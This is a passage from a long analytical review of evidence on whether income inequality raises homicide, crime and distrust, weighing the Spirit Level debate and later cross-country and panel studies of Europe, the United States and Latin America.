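The link between homicide and inequality is clearly the most fragile of the three, but Saunders goes too far when he concludes that the two are unrelated. Without the United States, inequality still accounts for 10% of the variation in homicide, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. With only 22 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.65, so the data neither establish a relationship nor rule one out.

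Wilkinson and Pickett reply that there is no standard method for deciding which countries to exclude, and that they kept every country to avoid accusations of cherry-picking. They also deny that the Nordic countries are outliers on trust, because those countries lie on the same trend line as the others. In a letter reprinted by Tax Research UK, they add that their combined index stays strongly related to inequality even after all the critics' exclusions. This is a fair defence of the index, but not of the homicide result.

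Rowlingson finds Saunders more selective than the book he criticises, since he sometimes removes whole blocs of countries, though she would have liked the book to test how much its results depended on outliers. Removing countries from the ends of the scale can also weaken a real relationship, because it reduces the variation in inequality. Suppose inequality accounts for 25% of the variation in some outcome. If the remaining countries differ only half as much in inequality, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, the share falls to 8%. If very high inequality does push up homicide, the United States is where the effect should show, but one country can't settle whether the cause is inequality or guns.

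The critics disagree about whether the correlation between inequality and trust depends on the Nordic countries. Snowdon says that it disappears without them in surveys from the 2000s. Saunders used a survey from 2005–07 with a wider set of countries and found that inequality still accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust when the Nordic countries were excluded.

### Culture and other explanations

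Saunders's main alternative explanation is historical. Four of the book's 23 countries are Nordic, and he counts another four (the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand) as "Anglo". The Nordic countries industrialised late and until recently had very homogeneous populations. He argues that this made their people willing to pay high taxes for one another's benefit, so cohesion produced equality, not the reverse. The English-speaking countries have a longer tradition of individualism, and three of the four are settler nations with diverse populations. If he is right, Britain would not reach Sweden's level of trust by adopting its taxes.

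He tests this by removing one or both blocs and checking whether inequality still matters in the remaining countries. For several of the book's outcomes, it doesn't. But trust and imprisonment, two of the three outcomes that bear on social breakdown, are still related to inequality without the Nordic countries, though more weakly, so Nordic culture can't fully explain either relationship. His alternative account, with cause and effect reversed, is harder to dismiss because a comparison at one point in time can't show which came first.

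Snowdon accuses Wilkinson and Pickett of using other explanations only when it suits them. They attribute Finland's high homicide rate to its many guns, but do not make the same allowance for the United States or Israel. They reply that the relationship between inequality and homicide across American states gets stronger once they allow for gun ownership. More generally, they say that adding factors unrelated to inequality would only create statistical noise. That is true of unrelated factors, but the critics argue that culture and history are related to inequality.

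Rowlingson points out that a researcher who controls for something that inequality changes, such as education, will underestimate inequality's effect. Adding more controls therefore does not always improve an estimate, and researchers have to use theory to decide which ones to include.

Simulations in *Why inequality is bad* (Nettle, 2018) show that correlations like those in the book would appear if an extra pound did more good for a poor person than for a rich one, even if culture and status anxiety had no effect. The even town and the split town, with their different robbery rates, are an example. Nettle thinks that this and the psychological effects probably both play a part.

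### Which problems to count

Homicide is the only crime in the book's index. Snowdon says that both police records and a European survey of victims show more crime, especially property crime, in more equal countries. Saunders adds that suicide, divorce, HIV infection and alcohol consumption are higher in more equal countries, and that people in unequal countries give more to charity. He combined such measures into a rival index that made equal countries look worse. He doesn't accept that conclusion, and built the index to show how easily the choice of outcomes can decide the result.

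Wilkinson and Pickett say they used homicide to measure crime because it is one of the few offences that countries record in comparable ways. For other problems, they say they included only those with a social gradient, which excludes alcohol consumption because rich and poor drink similar amounts. Saunders objects that crime has a steep gradient and that their book also discusses foreign aid, which can't have one. Rowlingson thinks the rule is reasonable but was applied inconsistently. Nobody had established that every problem had a gradient in every country, and in England obesity has no clear relationship with income.

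Property crime is the omission that matters for social breakdown. Poor data are a good reason to leave out police figures, but a weaker reason to leave out victim surveys that use the same questions in every country. The critics' finding also fits Kelly's results from American counties, where inequality was associated with violence but had no effect on property crime. So even taken at face value, the cross-country evidence supports a claim about homicide, not about crime in general.

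A similar objection applies to using trust as the measure of cohesion. People can evidently join voluntary groups without believing that most people can be trusted, and across 26 countries Saunders found no relationship between inequality and active membership of clubs, charities, unions and other such groups.

### The American states

The 2009 book also compared the 50 American states, which share a federal government and much of their culture. More unequal states also tended to do worse, and Wilkinson and Pickett report a correlation of −0.7 between inequality and trust. Saunders calls the agreement between the country and state data impressive on its face. But he found that a state's proportion of African-American residents predicted its homicide and imprisonment rates better than its inequality did, and that the association with inequality disappeared once he controlled for that proportion.

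Wilkinson and Pickett called this argument racist, saying it blamed people themselves instead of their economic position. Saunders rejects the charge and says that a correlation implies nothing about blame. Whoever is right, holding racial composition constant could remove either a confounder or part of inequality's effect on violence, because inequality between races might itself cause violence, as Blau and Blau suspected.

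Pickett and colleagues did not repeat this comparison in 2024, partly because the states' levels of inequality have become too similar. The range of their Ginis has halved since the first analysis. In 2021 Wisconsin and Iowa had the lowest Ginis, at 0.45, while New York had 0.51 and Delaware 0.53. As with the removal of outliers, this smaller variation makes any effect harder to detect. Pickett and colleagues add that every state is now more unequal than any other country in their sample, but the American survey counts income before tax, which makes the states look more unequal relative to countries whose figures are for income after tax.

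### Beyond the rich countries

Inequality varies fairly little among rich democracies compared with the world as a whole. Rowlingson suggests testing the theory on extreme cases such as Cuba, or Zaire under President Mobutu, where a small elite held almost everything.

Saunders had figures on trust from 26 countries, including Turkey, Mexico, Malaysia, Romania and Argentina. Inequality alone accounted for 38% of the variation in trust, and national income per person alone accounted for 59%. Because the least trusting countries were often poor as well as unequal, he also analysed the two together. A rise of one standard deviation in national income then went with a rise of 0.62 standard deviations in trust. The same rise in inequality went with a fall of 0.26 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.106).

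Wilkinson and Pickett object that their theory concerns rich countries, and that some of those Saunders added are too poor. Venezuela, the poorest, had an income per person of $12,156, a little over half of Portugal's. Saunders replies that they had themselves written that including poorer countries would make little difference. His argument on this point is stronger than theirs, but his result is less decisive than it looks. National income and equality tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate with 26 countries. And if trust helps countries to become rich, holding income constant will hide part of any effect inequality has on trust.

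For homicide, Wilkinson and Pickett rely on other researchers. In their letter on Tax Research UK, they say that 40 studies have linked homicide to inequality, and that inequality goes with worse health among the regions of Russia, among the provinces of China, and among rich and poor countries taken together. The number of studies shows that the pattern is common, but they could all be wrong in the same way if they all omit the same third factor. Rowlingson cites two reviews. In 2004, John Lynch and colleagues reviewed 98 studies and found little support for inequality as a major cause of differences in health between rich countries, but thought it might directly affect homicide in some places. In 2009, Andrew Leigh and colleagues found that more unequal countries usually have more crime, but that studies following the same places over time gave mixed results.

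## Crime when inequality rises or falls over time

Studies that follow the same places over time give mixed results partly because they cover different countries. In *Inequality and Violent Crime*, Fajnzylber, Lederman and Loayza (2002) concluded that inequality raises both homicide and robbery, even after they allowed for lasting differences between countries. In a reply, *Inequality and violent crime*, Neumayer (2005) argued that the link to robbery disappears in a larger sample.

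### The dispute over robbery

Fajnzylber and colleagues averaged crime and inequality over five-year periods, using 39 countries for homicide and 37 for robbery. Violent crime tends to persist, so their equation includes the previous period's crime rate. This creates a problem because a country's permanent features affect both its past and present crime. They dealt with it by using the generalised method of moments (GMM), in which earlier values of crime and inequality serve as instrumental variables for later ones. Unlike the coffee price, these instruments come from within the country. They are valid only if inequality ten years ago has no separate effect on crime today, which is doubtful if growing up in an unequal society does lasting harm.

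Neumayer took his figures on robbery and violent theft from Interpol, whereas the earlier study had used United Nations surveys. He averaged them over three-year periods from 1980 to 1997 and estimated the effect of inequality with fixed effects. The table gives his main results, converted to the percentage change in robbery for each extra Gini point.

| Method | Countries | Change in robbery per Gini point | 95% range |
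|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects, same countries and controls as the earlier study | 33 | +3.3% | 0.3% to 6.3% |
| Fixed effects, same countries, more controls | 33 | +2.3% | −0.1% to 4.8% |
| Fixed effects, more countries, more controls | 50 | +1.2% | −0.8% to 3.2% |
| Fixed effects, largest sample | 59 | +1.3% | −0.5% to 3.1% |
| Random effects | 50 | +2.7% | 0.9% to 4.6% |

Neumayer reproduced the earlier finding when he used only the countries in the earlier study, so the change from UN to Interpol data doesn't explain the disagreement. Extra controls, such as unemployment and democracy, lowered the estimate by more than a quarter. Adding 17 countries then roughly halved it. He found the same pattern when he measured inequality with the 80:20 ratio. He argues that the original sample was small and unrepresentative, with too many rich countries.

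The random-effects estimate is higher because it also uses differences between countries. It is reliable only if a country's lasting features, such as its culture, are unrelated to its inequality, and that assumption failed a statistical test. Neumayer therefore suspects that culture or something like it affects both inequality and crime.

He is right that the earlier result was fragile, but his own results do not show that inequality has no effect. The range for 50 countries extends up to 3.2%, close to the original estimate of 3.3%. A 3-point rise in the Gini could therefore have raised robbery by about 10%, or lowered it slightly. Robbery and the Gini were also correlated at 0.26 within countries before he added controls. The equation he gives has no separate constant for each year, so trends common to all countries could have biased the estimate in either direction.

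Neumayer concedes that fixed effects may fail to detect inequality's influence because inequality changed too little or was measured too poorly. But he points out that income and women's employment did not change much more than inequality did, and both were significantly related to robbery. This is a reasonable reply about the amount of change, but a less convincing one about measurement, since statisticians probably measure national income more consistently than they measure the Gini.

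### What happens with homicide

Neumayer had already studied homicide in a much larger sample of up to 117 countries. In *Good policy can lower violent crime*, he found that economic growth, higher incomes and respect for human rights were associated with lower homicide rates between 1980 and 1997. Policies to reduce inequality had no detectable effect.

In *Murder by Numbers*, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) updated the homicide data of Fajnzylber and colleagues, mainly with World Health Organization figures based on death certificates. Like Neumayer, they objected to the original work's two-step version of GMM, which makes results look more precise than they are when the sample is small. They still found that more unequal countries had more homicide. However, they left out country fixed effects because these discard most of the information when the variables change little. Their result is therefore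 closer to a comparison between countries than to a test of what happens when inequality rises.

They also suggest that inequality may matter through poverty, as it did in the split town. Murderers and their victims often come from the same social class, which fits this explanation better than the idea that killers target the rich. Inequality did not help predict civil war in their data, so a link to homicide does not necessarily extend to organised political violence.

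Kenworthy made a simpler comparison across his eighteen rich democracies, asking whether homicide fell less where inequality rose more. Countries that start with a lot of homicide have more room to improve, so he estimated how much each country's rate would have changed given its starting level and used the difference between that and the actual change. A larger rise in inequality was not associated with a worse trend in homicide, whether he measured inequality by the Gini among the bottom 99% of households or by the income share of the top 1%.

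But eighteen countries give only eighteen data points, so a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed. His homicide data also begin in 1986, seven years after his inequality data, so the comparison would miss any immediate effect of inequality in the early 1980s.

*Inequality and homicide, within-country and between country* (2025), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, is more recent and covers many more countries. It finds that countries with more inequality of income or consumption tend to have more homicide. Within countries, it finds a relationship in some places but none on average. An average of zero can hide real effects if, for example, rising inequality increases homicide in countries with weak police forces but accompanies falling homicide where a booming economy makes everyone richer. Still, knowing only that a country's inequality has risen does not help much to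 predict its homicide rate.

### Forty rich countries from 2000 to 2015

Researchers tested The Spirit Level's broader claim, about a whole set of social problems, by comparing 40 rich countries with one another and over time between 2000 and 2015. They started with 72 high-income countries and removed ten tax havens, twelve states with fewer than 300,000 people and ten countries with missing data. The remaining countries included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay, and Trinidad and Tobago, so the sample was less Western than the book's.

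They built a new index from six of the book's ten problems, equally weighted: life expectancy, infant mortality, teenage births, obesity, homicide and imprisonment. They left out trust because it is based on people's opinions and might be a route by which inequality causes other problems. To give inequality time to have an effect, they compared each year's index with the Gini from two years earlier.

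Comparisons between countries in the same year supported the book. In 2015, the correlation between the index and the Gini was 0.55, which accounts for 30% of the variation between countries. The correlation was positive in every year. National income was also correlated with the index, at −0.49 in 2015, and both relationships remained when the researchers analysed the two together. This contradicts the book's claim that further economic growth no longer helps rich countries. The book's choice of countries had hidden the relationship with income, which had no significant correlation with social problems in any single year when the researchers analysed only the 21 countries in the book's index.

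By contrast, changes in inequality over time had no detectable effect on the index, either among all 40 countries or among the 29 European ones, in models with constants for each country and each year. Rising national income did reduce social problems in Europe, though not in the full sample, so the method could detect at least one economic influence over this period. The researchers conclude that the claim about inequality seems to be right about differences between countries but wrong about changes within them.

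The evidence on crime is less direct than that conclusion suggests. Homicide is only one-sixth of the index, and imprisonment mainly measures punishment rather than crime. Imprisonment and obesity generally got worse over the period, while the other four problems improved. The researchers analysed these two groups separately and got similar results, but they still combined homicide with infant mortality, teenage births and life expectancy, so an effect on homicide alone could have gone undetected.

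The researchers also tested whether status anxiety connects inequality to social problems. They used surveys from 25 European countries that asked people whether others looked down on them because of their job or income, and whether others recognised the value of what they did. If Wilkinson and Pickett are right, more people should feel looked down on in unequal countries, and countries where many people feel this way should have more social problems.

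Only the second half of that prediction held. People felt looked down on more often in poorer countries, but not in more unequal ones once national income was taken into account. Satisfaction with social life was lower in unequal countries and accounted for about 35% of the relationship between inequality and the index. This fits weaker social ties better than feelings of inferiority as an explanation. But the finding comes from comparing countries at one point in time, so the problems in the index could also be making people unhappy with their social lives. Because changes in inequality had no effect on social problems, the researchers did not test whether anxiety linked the two.

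### Has inequality changed enough to test?

Defenders of the inequality theory can reply that sixteen years is too short. The 40-country comparison allowed only two years for inequality to affect the index, while Pickett and colleagues compared inequality in 2013 with outcomes six to nine years later. Even nine years would be too few for harm done in childhood to show. Kenworthy's longer comparison weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because some of the rise in inequality came late in the period he studied.

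They can also reply that inequality changes too little within a place to reveal an effect. *Local economic inequality and mortality* (Elstad, Heggebø and Dahl, 2024) makes this argument about deaths in Norway. Rune Jørgensen and Torkild Lyngstad had found that more unequal Norwegian municipalities had higher mortality, but the association practically disappeared when they added fixed effects. Elstad and colleagues calculated how much inequality had changed in the 424 municipalities between 1993 and 2013.

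The 90 most unequal municipalities had an average Gini of 0.439, and the 110 most equal had 0.348, a gap of 9 points. Changes over time within municipalities were far smaller. In more than half of the yearly observations, the Gini was within 2 points of the municipality's own average. It was more than 5 points away in only 133 of 8,904 observations, and only two of those came from the largest quarter of municipalities, where 74% of the population lived. Elstad and colleagues doubt that a change of 1 to 3 points could alter social life enough to affect health within a short time.

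How much the null results from studies of small changes in inequality count against the theory depends on how inequality does harm. If each extra point does a little damage, researchers could detect the small effects of these changes with enough data. But if only large differences damage a society, there would be no effect to detect, and the null results would be consistent with the theory. In that case, a modest rise in inequality should do no harm.

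Countries have a similar problem. In the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the typical spread of the Gini is about 6 points between countries but only about 1 point within a country over time. If one Gini point raised homicide by 3%, a typical change in inequality would add one or two killings a year in a country of 5 million people that has 50 killings a year. Chance alone often moves that total by seven in either direction, so researchers would need data from many countries and years to detect the effect.

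### A positive result from the OECD

Those figures on the Gini's spread come from *Economic growth, income inequality and lethal violence in developed countries* by Aransiola, Justus and Ceccato (2024), who nevertheless report that inequality raises homicide. They set out to study 36 OECD countries from 2000 to 2018, which would have given 684 yearly observations, but missing data left 205 for their main models.

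The researchers tried several methods before settling on a version of the generalized method of moments (GMM). Each estimate in the table is the change in homicides per 100,000 people for one extra Gini point. The average homicide rate in the data was 2.33 per 100,000.

| Method | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.02 |
| GMM, preliminary model | +0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 |
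| GMM, first main model | +0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| The same model with robust standard errors | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |

The first main model also includes the previous year's homicide rate, and about half of any increase carries over into the next year. A lasting rise of 3 Gini points would therefore add 0.15 homicides per 100,000 people at first and about 0.32 in the long run, a substantial increase of 14% over the average rate of 2.33.

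However, the result depends on how the uncertainty is calculated. Ordinary standard errors assume that the model's errors are about equally spread in all countries and years. A test indicated that they were not, but Aransiola and colleagues kept the assumption for their main results because the sample was small. With the robust standard errors in their appendix, which do not need this assumption, the range includes zero, so inequality has no clear effect in this model. A plain fixed-effects model gave a negative estimate, but it was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

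Another of their models lets the effect of inequality depend on the size of the economy, and here inequality stays significant even with robust standard errors. But the direction changes. The model's formula for the effect of inequality is:

`66.34 - 5.39*ln(GDP)`

`GDP` is the country's total output in millions of dollars, and `ln` is the natural logarithm. The formula falls to zero when output reaches about $220 billion and is negative for larger economies. In a country with an output of $1 trillion, then, one extra Gini point would reduce homicide by 0.08 per 100,000. This fits poorly with Aransiola and colleagues' statement that higher inequality increases homicide in all their models.

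Their finding about economic growth is also easy to misread because they use total output rather than output per person. They report that growth reduces homicide where GDP is low and increases it where GDP is high. The low group includes Luxembourg, Iceland and Ireland, while the high group includes Mexico and Turkey, so the groups reflect the size of each economy rather than how rich the country is. KTH's *Violent crime linked to wealth gap in richest countries* (2025), a news release from the Stockholm university where Ceccato works, nonetheless refers to richer and poorer countries and reports a strong link between inequality and violence, although the tables support a much more cautious conclusion.

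### The fall in American crime

The long fall in US crime since the early 1990s is hard to reconcile with the view that inequality is the main cause of crime. According to the FBI, the murder rate fell from 9.8 per 100,000 people in 1991 to 5.5 in 2000 and 4.4 in 2014. It jumped by nearly 30% in 2020 but was back to about 5 by 2024, and counts from large cities suggest another steep fall in 2025. The overall violent crime rate also declined, and in 2024 it was less than half its 1991 level.

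Death registrations also show the fall in killings, so changes in police recording can't explain it. *Are the geographic disparities in U.S. violent crime rising?* reports that these registrations cover 99% of American deaths. It also finds that homicide rates have become more similar across local labour markets since the 1960s.

How much inequality rose while crime fell depends on the measure. Kenworthy notes that inequality among the bottom 99% of Americans rose in the 1980s and early 1990s and then levelled off, while the gap between them and the top 1% kept widening. Over about three decades, the top 1%'s share of income rose by roughly ten percentage points. The fall in crime is therefore strong evidence against the idea that growing concentration of income at the top is enough to cause a crime wave. It is weaker evidence about gaps between ordinary households, since these stopped widening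 soon after crime began to fall.

The fall in the national murder rate during the 1990s doesn't rule out that rising inequality increased murder. Suppose that the Gini rose by 3 points over the decade and that each point raised murder by 3.3%, borrowing Neumayer's highest fixed-effects estimate for robbery. Rising inequality would then have increased murder by about 10%. Without it, the murder rate would have fallen from 9.8 to about 5.0, instead of to 5.5. The national figures can't show whether other causes reduced murder by 49% and rising inequality offset part of the fall, or whether they reduced it by 44% and inequality had no effect.

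Researchers have proposed many such causes, including more police, more imprisonment, the end of the crack cocaine epidemic and an ageing population. Homicide also fell in most other rich countries from the early 1990s, so causes specific to the United States are unlikely to explain the whole decline. The jump in murders in 2020 is also a problem for the inequality theory, because it happened far too quickly for a slow-moving Gini to be the main reason.

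### Less inequality but more violence in Latin America

In much of Latin America, by contrast, income inequality fell in the 2000s, partly because wages rose for less educated workers and poor families received cash payments, yet violence often stayed high. Brazil's Gini index fell from about 58 in 2001 to about 52 in 2014, according to the World Bank, while its homicide rate went from about 28 to about 30 per 100,000. The average homicide rate in OECD countries was 2.25 per 100,000 in 2018, according to Aransiola and colleagues.

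If the estimate of 3.3% per Gini point applied to Brazilian homicide, the 6-point fall should have reduced the rate by about 18%, from 28 to 23 per 100,000. Other factors must then have raised it by about 30%. That is possible, since drug markets, guns and the strength of the police can change much faster than the distribution of income. In Mexico, where killings rose sharply after 2006, the World Economic Forum's *Does inequality increase crime?* (2014) links inequality to drug-related homicides but not to others.

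Homicide trends varied across the region. Colombia's homicide rate roughly halved between 2002 and 2012, although its Gini fell by only a few points. Brazil's Gini of 52 is still very high by world standards, so its violence is compatible with the idea that high inequality keeps homicide high. It is much harder to reconcile with the idea that homicide closely follows changes in inequality from one decade to the next.

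## Trust when inequality rises or falls over time

Social trust follows the same puzzling pattern as homicide. People in more unequal countries trust strangers much less, but when inequality rises within a country, trust often doesn't change.

Gangl et al. combined 639 national surveys from 32 rich and formerly communist countries between 1980 and 2019. Across all the surveys, each extra Gini point goes with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in the share of people who say that most people can be trusted. But the relationship disappeared completely when they compared each country only with its own past. The relationship across all the surveys therefore does not show that inequality caused most of the fall in American trust, even though it predicts a fall of similar size. The American Gini rose by about 8 points over the four decades, which predicts a fall in trust of 12 percentage points,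 and the actual fall was about 15.

### Null results in America and Europe

Fairbrother and Martin (2013) found the same pattern within the United States in *Does inequality erode social trust?* They used the General Social Survey, which has included the standard trust question since the early 1970s, and fitted models that separate lasting differences between places from changes within them. People in more unequal states were less trusting, but since 1980 trust had not fallen further in the states where inequality rose most. Among counties, neither the level of inequality nor its change was significantly related to trust, although the survey has few respondents in any one county.

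*Less equal, less trusting?* (2018), by Orestes Hastings, followed the American states for longer, from 1973 to 2012. Hastings found some evidence that trust fell as inequality grew, but the finding depended on how the models handled time. Trust was falling while inequality was rising in most of the country, so a decline with other causes can look like an effect of inequality if the model doesn't include a separate national trend in trust. Once that trend is included, there is little left for inequality to explain.

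*Changes in Inequality and Generalized Trust in Europe* (Olivera, 2014) uses six rounds of the European Social Survey, with about 270,000 respondents in 34 countries between 2002 and 2012. Its trust score runs from 0 to 10 and combines three questions about whether most people can be trusted, try to be fair and try to be helpful. Denmark had the highest average, 6.80, and Turkey the lowest, 3.05.

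Olivera first pooled all the respondents and controlled for national income and personal characteristics such as education. Each extra Gini point was associated with a trust score 0.038 lower. When he averaged the answers by country and year and added fixed effects, the estimate became +0.014, with a 95% range from about −0.02 to +0.04. This range excludes the pooled estimate, so the result is evidence against an effect that large, not just a failure to detect one. If the pooled estimate were causal, a 3-point rise in the Gini would lower the score by 0.11, whereas the fixed-effects range allows a fall of at most about 0.05.

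He also tried the Gini before taxes and benefits, the income share of the top 1%, and a comparison of 17 countries using only 2002 and 2012. None of these showed an effect. Inequality also didn't change the share of people with very low or very high trust. Errors in the income data could still have hidden a modest effect, and ten years is a short time for a belief as stable as social trust to change.

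Trust did fall with other changes, such as rising crime. The trust score fell by about 0.14 where the share of people reporting a burglary or assault in their household over the previous five years rose by 5 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, but crime may reduce trust even when inequality stays the same.

### Wage gaps and younger Americans

Gould and Hijzen (2016), in *Growing Apart, Losing Trust?*, came to a different conclusion about the United States. They matched answers from the American National Election Studies, a series of voter surveys, with census data on wages in each state from 1980 to 2010. Their main measure was the gap between high wages (the 90th percentile) and low wages (the 10th), after removing whatever education, age, industry and occupation could explain. These unexplained gaps are the ones they expect to damage trust.

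Their models included a constant for each state and each survey year. Among people aged 20 to 45, an increase of 1 in this measure of inequality went with a fall of 0.909 in the share who trusted others. The measure rose by 0.067 between 1980 and 2000, which implies a fall in trust of 6 percentage points. Trust in this age group fell by about 14 points over the same period, after they adjusted for changes in education and other characteristics. They therefore attribute 44% of the fall to inequality.

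That figure is very uncertain. The 95% range around the 0.909 estimate implies that inequality could explain anywhere from about 5% to more than 80% of the fall. With only basic controls, the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant. Among people aged 46 to 65, it had the opposite sign but was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Gould and Hijzen suggest that older people formed their views when they were young and inequality was lower. That is plausible, but they can't confirm it with their data.

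The effect on trust also depended on the kind of inequality. Trust fell where low earners dropped further behind the middle, mainly among people without a college degree. A widening gap between the middle and the top had no clear effect on younger people after accounting for the gap at the bottom. Neither larger pay differences between graduates and others nor the income share of the top 1% affected trust. This pattern fits Zak and Knack's model, in which low wages reduce trust, better than it fits a general dislike of inequality. But hardship alone doesn't seem to be responsible, because trust didn't fall where poverty rose.

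Gould and Hijzen then analysed the same European survey as Olivera, with one more round of data. They found that an extra Gini point lowered trust by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas Olivera's estimate was slightly positive. The results probably differ partly because Gould and Hijzen took their Ginis from the OECD, which covered the countries and years of fewer than half of their respondents. They also used only the standard trust question and people aged 25 to 65. They call the Gini result robust, but it was not significant in either group when they analysed younger and older people separately with all their controls. After adjusting for national income and personal characteristics, they found no downward trend in European trust for inequality to explain.

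### When countries become richer as well as more unequal

All these studies cover one country or little more than a decade. To analyse larger changes, Gangl et al. combined six survey series with a total of nearly 919,000 respondents. They reduced the surveys' different answer choices to a yes or no on whether most people can be trusted. They also added constants for each survey series and type of question, so that a change in wording would not look like a change in trust.

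Their main argument is that rising prosperity had hidden the effect of inequality. Most of these countries became both richer and more unequal. If growth raises trust while inequality lowers it, the two effects can cancel out, and a study that looks only at inequality will find nothing. When Gangl et al. included national income per person, the effect of one Gini point went from zero to a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the share of trusting people. Each doubling of income raised that share by 7.1 points. The predicted change in trust is therefore:

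`7.1*log2(GDP_after/GDP_before) - 0.5*(Gini_after - Gini_before)`

Here `GDP` is national income per person, adjusted for inflation, and `log2` converts its growth into a number of doublings. Russia's income per person grew by about 30% from the early 1990s, which is 0.38 of a doubling and should have raised trust by 2.7 points. Its Gini rose by about 7 points, which should have lowered trust by 3.5 points. The expected net change is a fall of 0.8 points.

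Gangl et al. report that Russia is the only country in their data where these two changes together clearly reduced trust. Yet the predicted fall is less than one person in a hundred, after one of the sharpest increases in inequality in the sample. By these estimates, a doubling of income would offset a rise of about 14 Gini points. Gangl et al. put the figure at about 10, leaving aside the uncertainty in their estimates, but even a 10-point rise is more than almost any rich country has experienced.

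The model fits the United States less well. Income per person roughly doubled between 1980 and 2019, which should have added about 7 points to trust, and the 8-point rise in the Gini should have taken away 4. The model therefore predicts a 3-point rise in trust, but trust fell by about 15 points. Inequality may have contributed to the fall, but most of it must have had other causes.

### How fragile is the result?

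The table shows how the estimate changes with the model and the period. The models in the last two rows also let the effect of inequality vary with national income, and those rows show the effect at an average income. The ranges are approximate.

| What the model includes | Period | Change in trusting share per Gini point (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country constants only | 1980–2019 | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
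| Country constants and national income | 1980–2019 | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 |
| The same, with a constant for each period | 1980–2019 | −0.2 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| Effect varies with national income | 1980–2009 | −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 |
| Effect varies with national income | 2000–2019 | +0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 |

The third row adds a constant for each period, like the year constants in the regression equation for crime and inequality. The estimate shrinks by more than half and is no longer significant. Gangl et al. consider this test too strict because the period constants would absorb a real effect if inequality rose and reduced trust nearly everywhere. That is a fair objection, but without the constants, the estimate may include the effects of anything else that reduced trust in many countries at once. The effect of national income remains when the constants are added, so the evidence that prosperity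 raises trust is stronger than the evidence that inequality lowers it.

The estimate also depends heavily on the 1980s. Only 33 of the 639 surveys date from before 1990, but leaving them out halves the effect of inequality and makes it statistically insignificant. The surveys from 2000 onwards show no sign of harm, which agrees with Olivera's result for 2002 to 2012. Gangl et al. say that their findings may describe the past better than the present. Perhaps inequality changed too little after 2000 to have a visible effect, or perhaps people got used to it. The addition of eastern European countries to the data can't fully explain the change, because the effect also fades when the analysis covers only western countries.

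### Tolerance of inequality in richer countries

Gangl et al. also tested the "tunnel effect", which the economists Albert Hirschman and Michael Rothschild proposed in 1973. When traffic is stuck in a two-lane tunnel and one lane starts to move, drivers in the other lane are pleased at first because they expect their turn to come soon. If it doesn't, they get angry. Similarly, people in a growing economy may tolerate others getting rich while they expect to follow, but lose patience as time passes. Gangl et al. took this to mean that inequality should do more damage to trust as countries grow richer.

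Their estimates suggest that inequality reduces trust more when national income is higher. One extra Gini point reduces the share of people who trust others by 0.6 percentage points at an average level of national income, by 0.8 at twice that income, and by 0.4 at half. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). It is clearer when they compare people with the same education, age, sex and year of birth, with a fall of 0.9 points at an average income and 1.4 at twice the average.

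The tunnel effect is strong in western countries and absent in eastern Europe. This may mean people lose patience only after a country has been rich for some time. But the estimate partly compares countries that were already rich with countries that were not, so something else about western countries could explain the difference. The estimate doesn't necessarily show that the same people became less tolerant as their own country grew richer.

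Taxes and benefits appear to matter more in richer countries too. Gangl et al. measured redistribution as the number of Gini points by which taxes and benefits reduce inequality. One more point of redistribution had no clear effect on trust at an average national income, but at twice that income it raised the share of people who trust others by about 1.2 percentage points. If this is right, a rich country where market incomes become more unequal could protect trust by redistributing more, though a government that expands benefits may also be doing other things that raise trust.

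Growth does not raise everyone's trust equally. With each step up a five-step scale of education, people are about 7.5 percentage points more likely to trust others. When Gangl et al. adjust for education, age, sex and year of birth, the effect of doubling national income halves to 3.7 points. Much of the gain in trust from prosperity therefore seems to come from people being better educated, and someone whose own education hasn't changed gains less. In ten of the fifteen western countries with data going back to the 1980s, the model predicts that economic change since then has reduced such a person's trust. Gangl et al. treat education as a sign of personal success, but schooling may also raise trust for reasons that have little to do with growth.

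They also added unemployment to the model to check whether recessions could explain their results. This left the estimate for inequality at −0.4, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A rise of 5 percentage points in unemployment went with a fall of about 1 point in trust, but this estimate was also uncertain.

### Other possible causes

Immigration has made most rich countries more ethnically diverse over the same decades, and many researchers have linked diversity to lower trust. If diversity and inequality rise together, a study that leaves out diversity will exaggerate the harm from inequality. Gangl et al. added an index of ethnic diversity for the years up to 2014. The estimated effect of a one-point rise in the Gini was −0.4, close to the original −0.5 but no longer quite statistically significant, and diversity itself had no clear effect in that model.

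Olivera found more evidence that diversity matters. Trust fell in European countries where the number of home languages increased, and probably where more people described themselves as belonging to an ethnic minority. Discrimination was more closely linked to trust. People who said their group suffered discrimination scored 0.5 points lower on the trust scale than others, while members of ethnic minorities scored 0.2 points lower. The problem may therefore lie partly in how a society treats minorities rather than in diversity itself.

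Corruption could also affect both trust and inequality. People who have to bribe officials have good reason to be suspicious of others, and bribery favours those with money. Bo Rothstein and Eric Uslaner argued in 2005 that benefits for everyone build trust better than benefits for the poor alone, because they redistribute more, leave officials less discretion over who gets what, and don't mark out the poor as a separate group. Fixed effects remove the influence of corruption that has stayed the same for decades. But Olivera, Gangl et al., and Gould and Hijzen don't control for changes in corruption, so a campaign against it that raised trust and reduced inequality would lead them to overstate inequality's effect on trust.

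Trust could also decline because trusting older generations die and less trusting ones replace them. Gangl et al. allow for this by controlling for year of birth as well as age, and their estimate for inequality gets larger, so generational replacement doesn't explain their result. Inequality could still reduce trust by making newer generations less trusting. If people form their beliefs about strangers while growing up, as Gould and Hijzen's results by age hint, a rise in inequality would reduce trust gradually over several decades, and Olivera's ten years of data would miss most of the decline.

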